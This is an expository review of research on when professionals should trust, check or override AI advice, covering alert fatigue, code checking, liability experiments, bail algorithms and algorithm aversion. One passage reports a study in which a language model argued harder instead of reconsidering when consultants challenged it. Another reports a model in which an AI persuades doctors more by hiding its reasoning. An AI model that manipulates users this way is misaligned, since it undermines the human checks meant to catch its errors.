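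The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. The results mostly fit the first explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they got per visit. At that rate, if one clinician accepts 20% of reminders, a similar colleague who gets two more per visit would accept about 10%. About a quarter of reminders were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and clinicians who got more repeats accepted fewer reminders overall.

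Clinicians didn't seem to tire of individual reminders. Of six new ones the researchers tracked, only a flu vaccine reminder got a strong response that later declined, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated.

Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept alerts. This does not rule out time pressure as a reason why the breast radiologists dismissed marks, because the study had no measure of time pressure during a visit. Yearly totals depend heavily on how many hours someone works, and a part-time doctor can be just as rushed as a full-time one.

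Ignoring an alert can also be the right decision. Once a clinician had overridden a drug alert for a patient, the chance of overriding a repeat was 99.9%. If the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, another warning about combining them adds no useful information. Ancker and colleagues didn't judge which overrides were correct, so their figures can't show how many useful warnings clinicians missed among the useless ones.

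More recent research suggests that timing also matters. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reports that clinicians quickly dismiss alerts that appear when they open a patient's chart, because they have opened it to do something else. Most of the reminders in the New York study appeared at that moment. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some cases, staff deliberately switched the alarms off.

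An AI that comments on every case can easily create disagreements about cases that professionals had not doubted. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that doctors ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are in serious doubt. The hospital's AI gave its opinion on every scan, so the radiologists had to deal with disagreements even about the easy ones.

### How researchers check AI-written code

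O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, asked researchers who write code to describe one occasion when they had used AI and how they had decided that the result was acceptable. The 506 usable answers date from the summer of 2025, and nearly all came from the United States. Many people mentioned more than one check:

| Check | Share of answers |
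|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Did the math by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a different AI | 0.4% |

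O'Brien and colleagues think the most useful distinction is whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the AI. Running the code or asking the AI to explain it does not, and code that runs without an error can still drop half the data. Reading documentation, comparing with a known result, asking a colleague and calculating by hand all bring in outside evidence. At most a fifth of the answers mention any of these four checks, even assuming that nobody used more than one.

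Some outside checks take little effort. One researcher made two small data files for which the right answer was obvious and ran the code on them. Another used a function with math that they "didn't fully understand, and didn't need to fully understand," and checked that it returned the results they expected. Like Dr. T, both researchers tested the answer without knowing how the AI had arrived at it.

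Tasks also differ in how much checking they need. Someone who asks for thicker lines on a chart can see at once whether the AI has made them thicker. Fixing errors is riskier, because an error message can disappear while the code is still wrong. Of the 88 people who described using AI to fix errors, 31 mentioned running the code and no other check.

People's confidence in their checking was almost unrelated to how much checking they described (a correlation of 0.05), but it correlated at 0.33 with their confidence in the AI. One possible reason is that people were partly relying on trust in the AI instead of checking. Another is that they wrote short answers and left out checks they had done. The study relies on what people remembered and chose to write down, so the true rates of checking could well be higher. More experienced programmers didn't describe noticeably different checks, although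 they were more confident in their ability to judge the output.

### What changes when the AI can answer questions

Unlike the hospital's tools, a language model can respond to questions. If Dr. D had been using one, she could have asked why it chose 11 years 8 months and received a fluent answer within seconds. That answer might have pointed her to a bone she had overlooked, but it might also have been a plausible story unrelated to how the model reached its estimate. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right.

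Questioning a model can also make it argue harder. Lifshitz, who worked on the radiology study, co-wrote *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that when the consultants challenged the AI's analysis, it argued more forcefully instead of reconsidering. A summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the AI sometimes gave them large amounts of data they hadn't asked for. Lifshitz told the business school MIT Sloan that this behavior compromises the whole idea of keeping a human in the loop.

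That conclusion goes too far for a study of one model. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, points out that the model was GPT-4 from 2023. He also doubts that the consultants' business problem had a single correct answer, and a model that defends a reasonable recommendation isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. Newer models may respond differently when challenged, but a model that changed its answer every time would be no more useful to the person checking it.

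What matters is whether the model defends right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and, when challenged, stands by 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. After it has stood by an answer, the chance that the answer is right is still 80%, so the user has learned nothing. If it stands by 90% of its right answers and only 30% of its wrong ones, the chance rises to

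$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 92\%$$

A user who doesn't know these rates can't tell how much a confident defense is worth.

The lung radiologists' approach carries over better than questioning does, at least where the user can examine something besides the AI's answer. A lawyer can read the court ruling a model cites, much as Dr. T looked at the marked tissue. But a long memo takes more work to check than a circle on a scan, because it may contain dozens of claims.

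Language models can also help produce the evidence. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that coding tools should offer a small dataset on which scientists can test the code themselves. Newer AI agents can write and run such tests on their own. The scientist still has to judge whether the tests would have caught a mistake that matters, which takes time and knowledge of the data.

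## When is it reasonable to reject advice that one cannot check?

A professional who can't examine the evidence behind an AI's answer can still compare two track records, the AI's and their own. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows bleeding in the brain. The professional gets 80% of such questions right and the AI gets 88% right. Their errors are independent, which means that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the professional gets wrong than on any others. Over 1,000 cases, the expected results are:

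| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Professional right | 704 | 96 |
| Professional wrong | 176 | 24 |

The AI and the professional disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in 272 of 1,000 cases. The AI is right in 176 of those, about 65%, so a professional who knows nothing else about the case should follow it. Always following the AI would produce 120 errors in the 1,000 cases, compared with 200 from always overriding it.

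Now suppose the professional believes that the AI is right only 75% of the time. By the same arithmetic, they would expect 350 disagreements and expect the AI to be right in 150 of them, or 43%, so overriding it looks correct. Their reasoning is sound, but they rely on the AI too little because they underestimate its accuracy, and many professionals have no way to get a better estimate.

For a professional who is right with probability *p* and an AI that is right with probability *q*, the general formula is

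$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p) + p(1-q)}$$

This is above one half exactly when *q* is larger than *p*, so the professional should side with whichever of the two is more accurate. But the percentages have to fit the case at hand. Suppose the professional is 95% sure of an answer, and is right 95% of the time when that confident. The AI is then right in only 28% of disagreements, so overriding it is reasonable even though the AI is more accurate on average.

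The AI's accuracy also depends on which answer it gives. The software in the earlier example, which marks possible cancers, classifies 90% of scans correctly, but only one in twelve of its marks is right. A radiologist deciding whether to believe a mark needs the one-in-twelve figure.

People and AI systems may also fail on the same hard cases. If both were wrong on 80 of the 1,000 cases instead of 24, they would disagree only 160 times, and the AI would be right in 120 of those, or 75%. Shared errors make the AI more likely to be right when the two disagree. They also make agreement less reassuring, because about 10% of the agreed answers would be wrong instead of about 3%.

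### What a check is worth

When the professional and the AI disagree, the AI has about a 35% chance of being wrong. If a correct decision costs nothing, following the AI therefore has an expected cost of about 35% of what an error costs. A conclusive check removes that risk, so it is worth buying only if it costs less than that. If an error costs a company $10,000, for instance, the company should pay at most about $3,500 for the check.

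The same check is worth far less when the professional and the AI agree. Both are wrong in about 3% of those cases, so the company should pay no more than about $330 for the check. If the company checks every output equally, it spends most of its effort on these cases, where checking helps least.

Most checks aren't conclusive. Suppose the professional asks a colleague who has an independent view and is right 60% of the time on such cases. If the colleague sides with the professional, the AI is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the answer can't change the decision and the check is worth nothing. A second opinion is useful only if it is right more than about 65% of the time. One that is right 90% of the time cuts the expected loss from 0.35 to 0.10, so it is worth up to 0.25. Dr. D's second look at the same X-ray may be a weak check of this kind, because it can easily repeat the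 mistakes of the first.

### Adding blame

So far an error has cost the same no matter who made it. But a professional may expect more blame for one kind of error than for another. Let an error made by following the AI cost the professional *k* times as much as an error of their own. In a disagreement, following the AI then costs 0.353*k* on average and overriding it costs 0.647. Overriding is cheaper for the professional whenever

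$$k > \frac{0.647}{0.353} \approx 1.8$$

If *k* is 2, overriding is the rational choice for the professional, but it is bad for the patients or clients because it produces about 65 errors per 100 disagreements instead of 35.

Blame can also lead professionals to follow advice they should reject. Suppose the AI is right only 75% of the time, so that the professional should override it when they disagree. If people blame the professional more than 1.33 times as heavily for an error made by overriding the AI as for one made by following it, the professional can expect less blame by following it. Errors then rise from 43 to 57 per 100 disagreements.

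Fear of blame also makes checking more attractive. With *k* at 2 and the original accuracy figures, a conclusive check saves the professional 0.65 but prevents errors worth only 0.35 to everyone else. Some checking that looks excessive to outsiders may be a way to avoid blame.

### Overlooked or judged differently?

A professional who considers why the AI disagrees can do better than one who only compares averages. *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Doctors* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for disagreement. The AI may have detected something the doctor overlooked (an attention difference), or the two may have seen the same signs and weighed them differently (a comprehension difference). If the AI doesn't explain its answer, the doctor can't be sure which of these happened.

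In the model, an abnormality in one of two tests indicates disease, and an abnormality in the other is noise. The doctor and the AI can each miss an abnormality or be wrong about which test matters, but neither ever detects an abnormality that isn't there. The interesting case is when the doctor thinks the patient is healthy and the AI classifies the patient as ill.

If the doctor can see what the AI detected, their response depends on which test the AI relied on. If the AI found an abnormality in the test the doctor considers decisive, the doctor always changes the diagnosis, however skilled they are, because they must have missed something. If the AI relied on the other test, the doctor changes the diagnosis only if they are poor enough at judging which test matters.

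A doctor who sees only the AI's answer has to average over the two:

$$P(\text{ill}) = P(\text{overlooked})\,P(\text{ill} \mid \text{overlooked}) + P(\text{judged differently})\,P(\text{ill} \mid \text{judged differently})$$

Suppose an AI diagnoses an illness that a doctor did not, and the doctor cannot see its reasons. The doctor changes the diagnosis if the overall probability of illness is at least one half. The doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that they overlooked something, in which case the patient is 90% likely to be ill, and a 40% chance that the AI's answer reflects a difference of judgment, in which case the patient is 30% likely to be ill. The overall probability is 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66, so the doctor follows the AI. If the doctor could see the AI's reasons, they would reject its answer whenever it came from a difference of judgment. Li and colleagues conclude that an AI can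 be more persuasive when it reveals less of its reasoning.

Being more persuasive doesn't make the final diagnosis more accurate. In this example, the doctor who follows the unexplained answer is right 66% of the time, while the one who can see the reasons is right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82% of the time.

In the model, hiding the AI's reasons improves accuracy only when doctors care about their reputation. When the reasons are visible, highly skilled doctors keep their own view if they see that the AI just weighed the signs differently. Less skilled doctors do the same to look skilled, even when the AI's judgment is better than theirs. When nobody can see the reasons, highly skilled doctors defer to the AI, and less skilled doctors can do so too without looking unskilled. Hiding the reasons helps on average only if enough doctors are less skilled. Li and colleagues prove this result for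 doctors who care only about reputation, though they expect it to hold whenever career concerns are strong enough.

Li and colleagues use the model to explain why the radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study tended to follow the AI on lung scans and disregard it on mammograms. An AI mark on a lung scan probably points to a nodule the radiologist missed, while a mark on a mammogram more often reflects a difference of judgment. The model could also explain the bone-age results. A radiologist reading a single X-ray of a hand has little to overlook, and so little reason to think the AI detected something more.

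The paper also says that not seeing an AI's reasons encourages doctors to seek a second look when they disagree with it. But the paper's supporting example covers a much narrower case, in which the AI never detects anything and the doctor and the AI already agree that the patient is healthy.

### Tools of unknown quality

All these calculations need an estimate of the AI's accuracy. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof showed that buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one, a "lemon", may pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then stop selling, and the average quality falls.

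AI users can face a similar problem. Suppose half of the available tools are right 92% of the time and the other half 60%, and a professional who is right 80% of the time can't tell which kind they have. A tool picked at random is right 76% of the time, so it is reasonable for the professional to reject its advice when the two disagree, even though half of the tools would have improved their work.

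*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave in such a market. Participants worked on three kinds of task, one of which was spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the ten were lemons. Some participants saw no information about the systems' quality, and others saw each system's accuracy score. A third group, in a market full of lemons, also saw a data quality score, which represented how well a system would cope with new cases.

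People who saw no accuracy scores didn't behave as the theory predicts. They used AI too little when lemons (low-quality systems) were rare and too much when lemons were common, even when this hurt their results. Seeing the scores didn't make people hand over more decisions, but it helped them choose better systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons.

The group that saw both scores avoided the lemons but handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They did about 20% worse than if they had handed over every decision. Uncertainty about quality therefore can't be the only reason people reject good advice. The experiment also simulated a market so large that experience with one system taught participants little about the next. A hospital that uses the same software for years should be able to learn more, if it records how the software's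 answers turned out.

### How jurors judge doctors

Some doctors fear blame whether they follow an AI's recommendation or not. In an interview in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist said that a doctor who simply trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died. Other doctors worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendation.

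Some legal scholars had expected the law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts favor standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on about 2,000 US adults. Each read about a doctor who treated a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

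Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received:

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Larger dose, AI agreed | Larger dose, AI disagreed |
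|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(For German doctors, the paper prints 60.07 instead of 6.07, a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In every row, a doctor who gave a dose against the AI's advice was rated lower than one who gave the same dose on its advice. In 2020, going against the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the larger dose instead of the standard one lowered it by only 0.68. Both studies emphasize that people judged accepting and rejecting *nonstandard* advice about equally. This is because a doctor given such advice had to go against either the AI or standard care, and the two penalties partly canceled out.

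Tacconelli and colleagues present their US results as a successful replication, and the pattern held, but the penalty for going against the AI fell from 1.22 points in the earlier study to 0.42. People may have become less impressed by AI, though the later study also worded its question differently. Some of the German differences are small enough to be chance, including the 0.24-point gap between the doctors' two ratings for the standard dose.

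Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that came closer to a verdict than ratings of reasonableness do. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a bleed in the brain. When the case didn't mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

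These results give radiologists different incentives depending on what the AI reports. Jurors are harshest on a radiologist who dismisses a correct alarm, while a false alarm that leads to an unnecessary scan is less likely to end in court. If the AI calls a scan clear but the radiologist suspects a bleed, agreeing with the AI offers little legal protection, since half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed. The legally safest course is often to report anything that either the radiologist or the AI suspects, even when that means rejecting the AI's all-clear.

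In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein's colleague Grayson Baird says that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients face the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests because of this caution.

When both the radiologist and the AI had missed a bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results are wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that without this information, people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Published error rates could therefore help professionals decide when to override the AI, and could protect them when a reasonable override turns out badly.

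The order of work matters to jurors too. In a second experiment by the same group, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had looked both before and after. The radiologist missed the bleed in both cases, so the extra reading reduced the doctor's legal risk without helping the patient. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein acknowledges that reading twice takes longer and says that each practice has to weigh the time against the legal risk.

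Doctors could also avoid the penalty for disagreeing with AI by not using it at all. *Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) models this choice, in which using AI reduces uncertainty about the patient but can also change the doctor's liability. The figures from Bernstein's first experiment suggest that avoiding AI protects only a doctor who would rarely accept its correct flags. If a radiologist would miss 100 bleeds without help, the AI flags 88 of them, and every bleed still missed goes to court, the radiologist would lose about 56 cases without AI. With AI, a radiologist who never changed their mind would lose about 72, but one who accepted half of the correct flags would lose about 39.

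### Bail recommendations as cover

Mock jurors and the doctors they read about have nothing at stake, but Kentucky's bail rulings provide evidence from real decisions. After an arrest there, a judge decides over the phone, in a few minutes, whether the person must post money to leave jail. Court officers used a simple points checklist to rate each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and could tell the judge whether it was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but officers calculated the risk the same way as before.

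*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction in about 131,000 cases. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants. The recommendation followed automatically from a risk level that judges could already hear, so it should have changed nothing if they used the checklist only for information.

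The new law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases, and adjusts for the rest. For defendants just below the high-risk line, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, or about 5 to 6 percentage points. Judges also became more lenient with people accused of minor offenses who had no risk factors, even though a "low risk" label could have added little to what judges already knew about them.

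Albright's explanation is blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the decision looks like a mistake. If the judge keeps that person in jail, nobody can show that release would have been safe. In Albright's model, a judge therefore requires money bail when

$$P(\text{jailed}) \times \text{cost of jailing} < P(\text{misconduct}) \times \text{blame for release}$$

Suppose money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3. Release carries a 20% risk of misconduct, and the judge counts the resulting blame as a loss of 10. The expected loss is 1.5 from money bail and 2 from release, so the judge requires money. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame to 7, the expected loss from release falls to 1.4 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

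The court data don't record blame, so the case for this explanation depends mainly on ruling out new information as the cause. Judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a sign of how lenient the legislature wanted them to be. They also had to give a reason for overriding it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Either could explain some of the change.

Elections offer another test because they expose judges to more public scrutiny. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the added compliance did little for safety. The judges may have been using the algorithm as cover, but a judge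 who wanted to look tough before an election would detain more high-risk defendants even without its advice.

### Looking competent

People can also lose standing without a lawsuit or an election. Albright mentions research by Almog and colleagues (2024) on tennis, where a machine can publicly overrule a human official. A mistake does more harm to the person who made it when a machine overrules them in public, so that person has a reason to avoid visible disagreements with the machine.

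A professional who wants to look competent may also have a reason to reject AI advice. Li and colleagues point out that a doctor who defers to the AI may seem less skilled than it and therefore easier to replace. They cite *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007). Jurors, by contrast, think less of a doctor who ignored the computer's advice. They already know that the patient came to harm and, in most of these experiments, whether the AI was right.

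### Lawyers' duty to review

Lawyers face explicit penalties for accepting AI output unchecked. Williams cites a database with more than 2,293 incidents of AI-invented material in legal cases. In March 2026, New York's court system adopted a policy that permits AI and offers judges a model rule. Where a judge adopts the rule, anyone who files a document must carefully review the AI's contribution and independently make sure that it contains no invented cases or statutes. By signing the filing, they certify that they did this review, and the court can sanction them if they didn't. The rule also applies to people who represent themselves, who may have no legal training and no other help.

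In the earlier calculation, the rule raises *k*, the loss from an error made by following the AI. This works well for invented cases, because looking up a citation takes a few minutes and nearly always settles whether the case exists, so the effort of checking is much smaller than the loss from an error. The rule does little about precedents that the AI left out. The New York City Bar Association advises lawyers to supplement AI research with human research, which could catch such omissions but would use up much of the time the AI saved.

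The American Bar Association allows lawyers to check less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. But Williams finds that the published tests use methods too different for their results to be compared, and that they don't measure how serious the errors are or how easily lawyers catch them. In tests of earlier systems, commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17–33% of questions. On yes-or-no questions, a lawyer who is right 80% of the time should follow a tool with a 17% error rate when they disagree, because the tool would be right in 55% of disagreements. With a 33% error rate, the tool would be right in only 34% of disagreements, and the lawyer should override it.

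New York's courts have declared general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing by their own judges and staff. A blanket rule like this is easier to defend when users can't tell good tools from bad ones, but it also excludes any tool that would have helped. But in 2024 a New York State Bar Association task force raised the possibility that lawyers could have a duty to use AI. A lawyer might then have to justify rejecting its advice without having reliable error rates to cite.

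## What do visible errors and inconsistent answers do to trust?

Professionals who have no reliable error rates for an AI may have to judge it mostly by the mistakes they happen to see. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments on how seeing such mistakes affects people's choices. Nearly 2,400 lab volunteers and online workers could bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model make predictions were less willing to bet on it, even though it beat the humans in every experiment.

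### Betting against a better forecaster

In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how real past students had ranked among their classmates. Some people practiced on 15 students and saw how far off their own forecasts were. Others saw how far off the model's forecasts were, or saw both sets of errors, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

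People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model wasn't very accurate. During practice its predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for the participants. In two other experiments, people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose it, but the effect was much weaker. In one of these two experiments, the effect among people who had seen the model outperform them could have been due to chance.

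People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human ones. In all four experiments that tested this, people lost confidence in the model after seeing its results. Seeing the human's errors lowered confidence in the human in only one experiment, even though those errors were larger.

Some of that lost confidence was justified. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. After seeing its results, people lowered their estimate to about 15, which was closer to the truth. Their mistake was turning to human forecasters, who ranked only about 2 states exactly right.

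### Algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people can also prefer algorithms. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the same estimate of 163 pounds (one pound too low) and could then revise their guess. The researchers told some of them that an algorithm had produced the estimate, and others that it was the average of other people's guesses. On average, the first group moved 45% of the way from their original guess to the estimate, and the second group moved 30%. Other researchers who were asked to predict the outcome of a similar experiment expected the opposite.

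People can prefer an algorithm and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 people, while the human advice came from one person. They gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24. If a participant is no better at guessing than those 314 people, and everyone's errors are independent, the best weight for the average of all 314 guesses is 314/315, or more than 0.99.

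Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online workers with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. Both groups estimated the weight in the photograph and the probability of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by a certain date. The online workers relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals relied little on either, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of online workers who received the same algorithmic advice.

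The professionals discounted human advice too, so their behavior is not really algorithm aversion. The result for accuracy also depends on only three events, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12% chance that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyberattack, and one did. The professionals read only that the number came from an algorithm, and nothing about its track record, so as people who make forecasts for a living they had some reason to discount it.

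### Why the results differ

The main difference between the studies is whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past forecasts, most people bet on the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who hadn't seen the algorithm's results also preferred it or had no clear preference.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgment is the alternative. In the repeated airline task, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's forecast, but only 66% chose it over their own. People were more confident in their own forecasts than in a stranger's.

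A radiologist compares the AI with their own judgment, has years of training and sees some of the AI's mistakes. Each of those conditions reduced people's use of the algorithm in these experiments. But the radiologist may be more accurate than the AI, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were always better off choosing the model. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a "softer" form of algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgment without clear evidence about which is more accurate. Many professionals lack that evidence, and their preference for human judgment isn't obviously a mistake.

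### Hoping to be exactly right

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) give another reason why people choose a worse forecaster. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that people have *diminishing sensitivity to error*, meaning that being off by 2 instead of 0 bothers them more than being off by 12 instead of 10. People may therefore prefer a forecaster who is sometimes exactly right and sometimes far off over one who is always fairly close.

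Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always off by 4 points, while a human expert is exactly right 40% of the time and off by 9 points otherwise. The expert's average error is 5.4 points, so the algorithm is better on average. But if a person's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, the expected dissatisfaction is

$$\text{algorithm: } \sqrt{4} = 2, \qquad \text{expert: } 0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times \sqrt{9} = 1.8$$

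and that person prefers the expert.

This preference matters most when the outcome is hard to predict, because even the best possible algorithm is then rarely exactly right. *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, describes how participants turned to their own predictions more often as uncertainty rose, even when they recognized that the algorithm was better on average. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, people kept to human forecasts when they learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal, even if they believed the algorithm would do better.

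Diminishing sensitivity can't explain all of the earlier results. In the larger airline experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model's results bet on the model, compared with 55% of those who had. If people cared only about the chance of a perfect forecast, both figures should have been close to 100%.

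*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies in which laypeople cared more about being exactly right than about keeping their average error small. That preference is sensible when a near miss is as bad as a large one. For example, a lawyer may lose a case by filing a day late, just as they would by filing a month late. The preference makes less sense when estimating a child's bone age, because an error of two months leaves the estimate much more useful than an error of two years. It explains little about how people judge yes-or-no answers, since every wrong answer is equally wrong.

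### Knowing why a system errs

People may lose less trust in a system if they know why it makes mistakes. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of a military training area, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first but came to distrust even reliable versions after seeing errors. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, the students trusted it more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

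A good explanation of an AI's errors should raise trust in some cases and lower it in others. Suppose software puts one mark on each of 100 scans, and 80 of the marks are right. The hospital finds that 15 of the 20 errors are on the 20 scans in which the patient moved. The radiologist then knows that a mark is right only 25% of the time on a blurred scan and 94% of the time on a sharp one. An explanation that only makes the errors seem understandable doesn't tell the radiologist which marks to doubt, and it can make them more forgiving of a bad tool.

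### False alarms and misses

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* distinguishes two responses to an alarm system. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is holding back as long as it is silent. Compliance should depend on how often the alarms are right, and reliance on how often the silence is. In the earlier cancer example, only one in twelve of the software's marks was right, but only one of the 892 unmarked scans contained a cancer. A radiologist should therefore be skeptical when that software marks a scan but trust it when it leaves one unmarked.

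With a stricter threshold, the software might mark only 5 of the 10 cancers and 5 healthy scans. Half the marked scans would then contain a cancer, but an unmarked scan would be about four and a half times as likely as before to contain one.

The effects of false alarms and misses on trust are not fully separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. In their experiments, false alarms made people slower to believe alarms and less trusting of the system when it was silent, whereas misses affected only their trust in its silence. In another experiment, each kind of error damaged people's responses to both alarms and silence, though not equally. False alarms could do more harm partly because they are easier to notice. A false alarm interrupts someone's work, while a miss may be discovered months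 later or never.

A professional's own decisions also affect which AI errors they see. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor learns the truth only by acting, for example by taking a biopsy. If the AI recommends a biopsy and the doctor declines, no one finds out whether the AI was right. The doctor learns how good the AI's recommendations are only by following them, so a skeptic may never see the evidence that would change their mind. In some situations, even a perfectly rational doctor never learns the AI's true accuracy and keeps overruling it.

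### When the same question gets different answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because it normally picks each word partly at random. A user who sees conflicting answers has reason to doubt them, even without knowing the right one. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied how people react by asking 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The participants then read one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others wrongly named Germany.

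People who read conflicting passages thought less of the AI's abilities and were less likely to adopt its answer. The table counts those whose first answer differed from the one that all or most of the passages gave:

| First answer | AI passages | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | All correct | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Right | All wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Wrong | Two of three correct | 27 of 38 (71%) |
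| Right | Two of three wrong | 11 of 16 (69%) |

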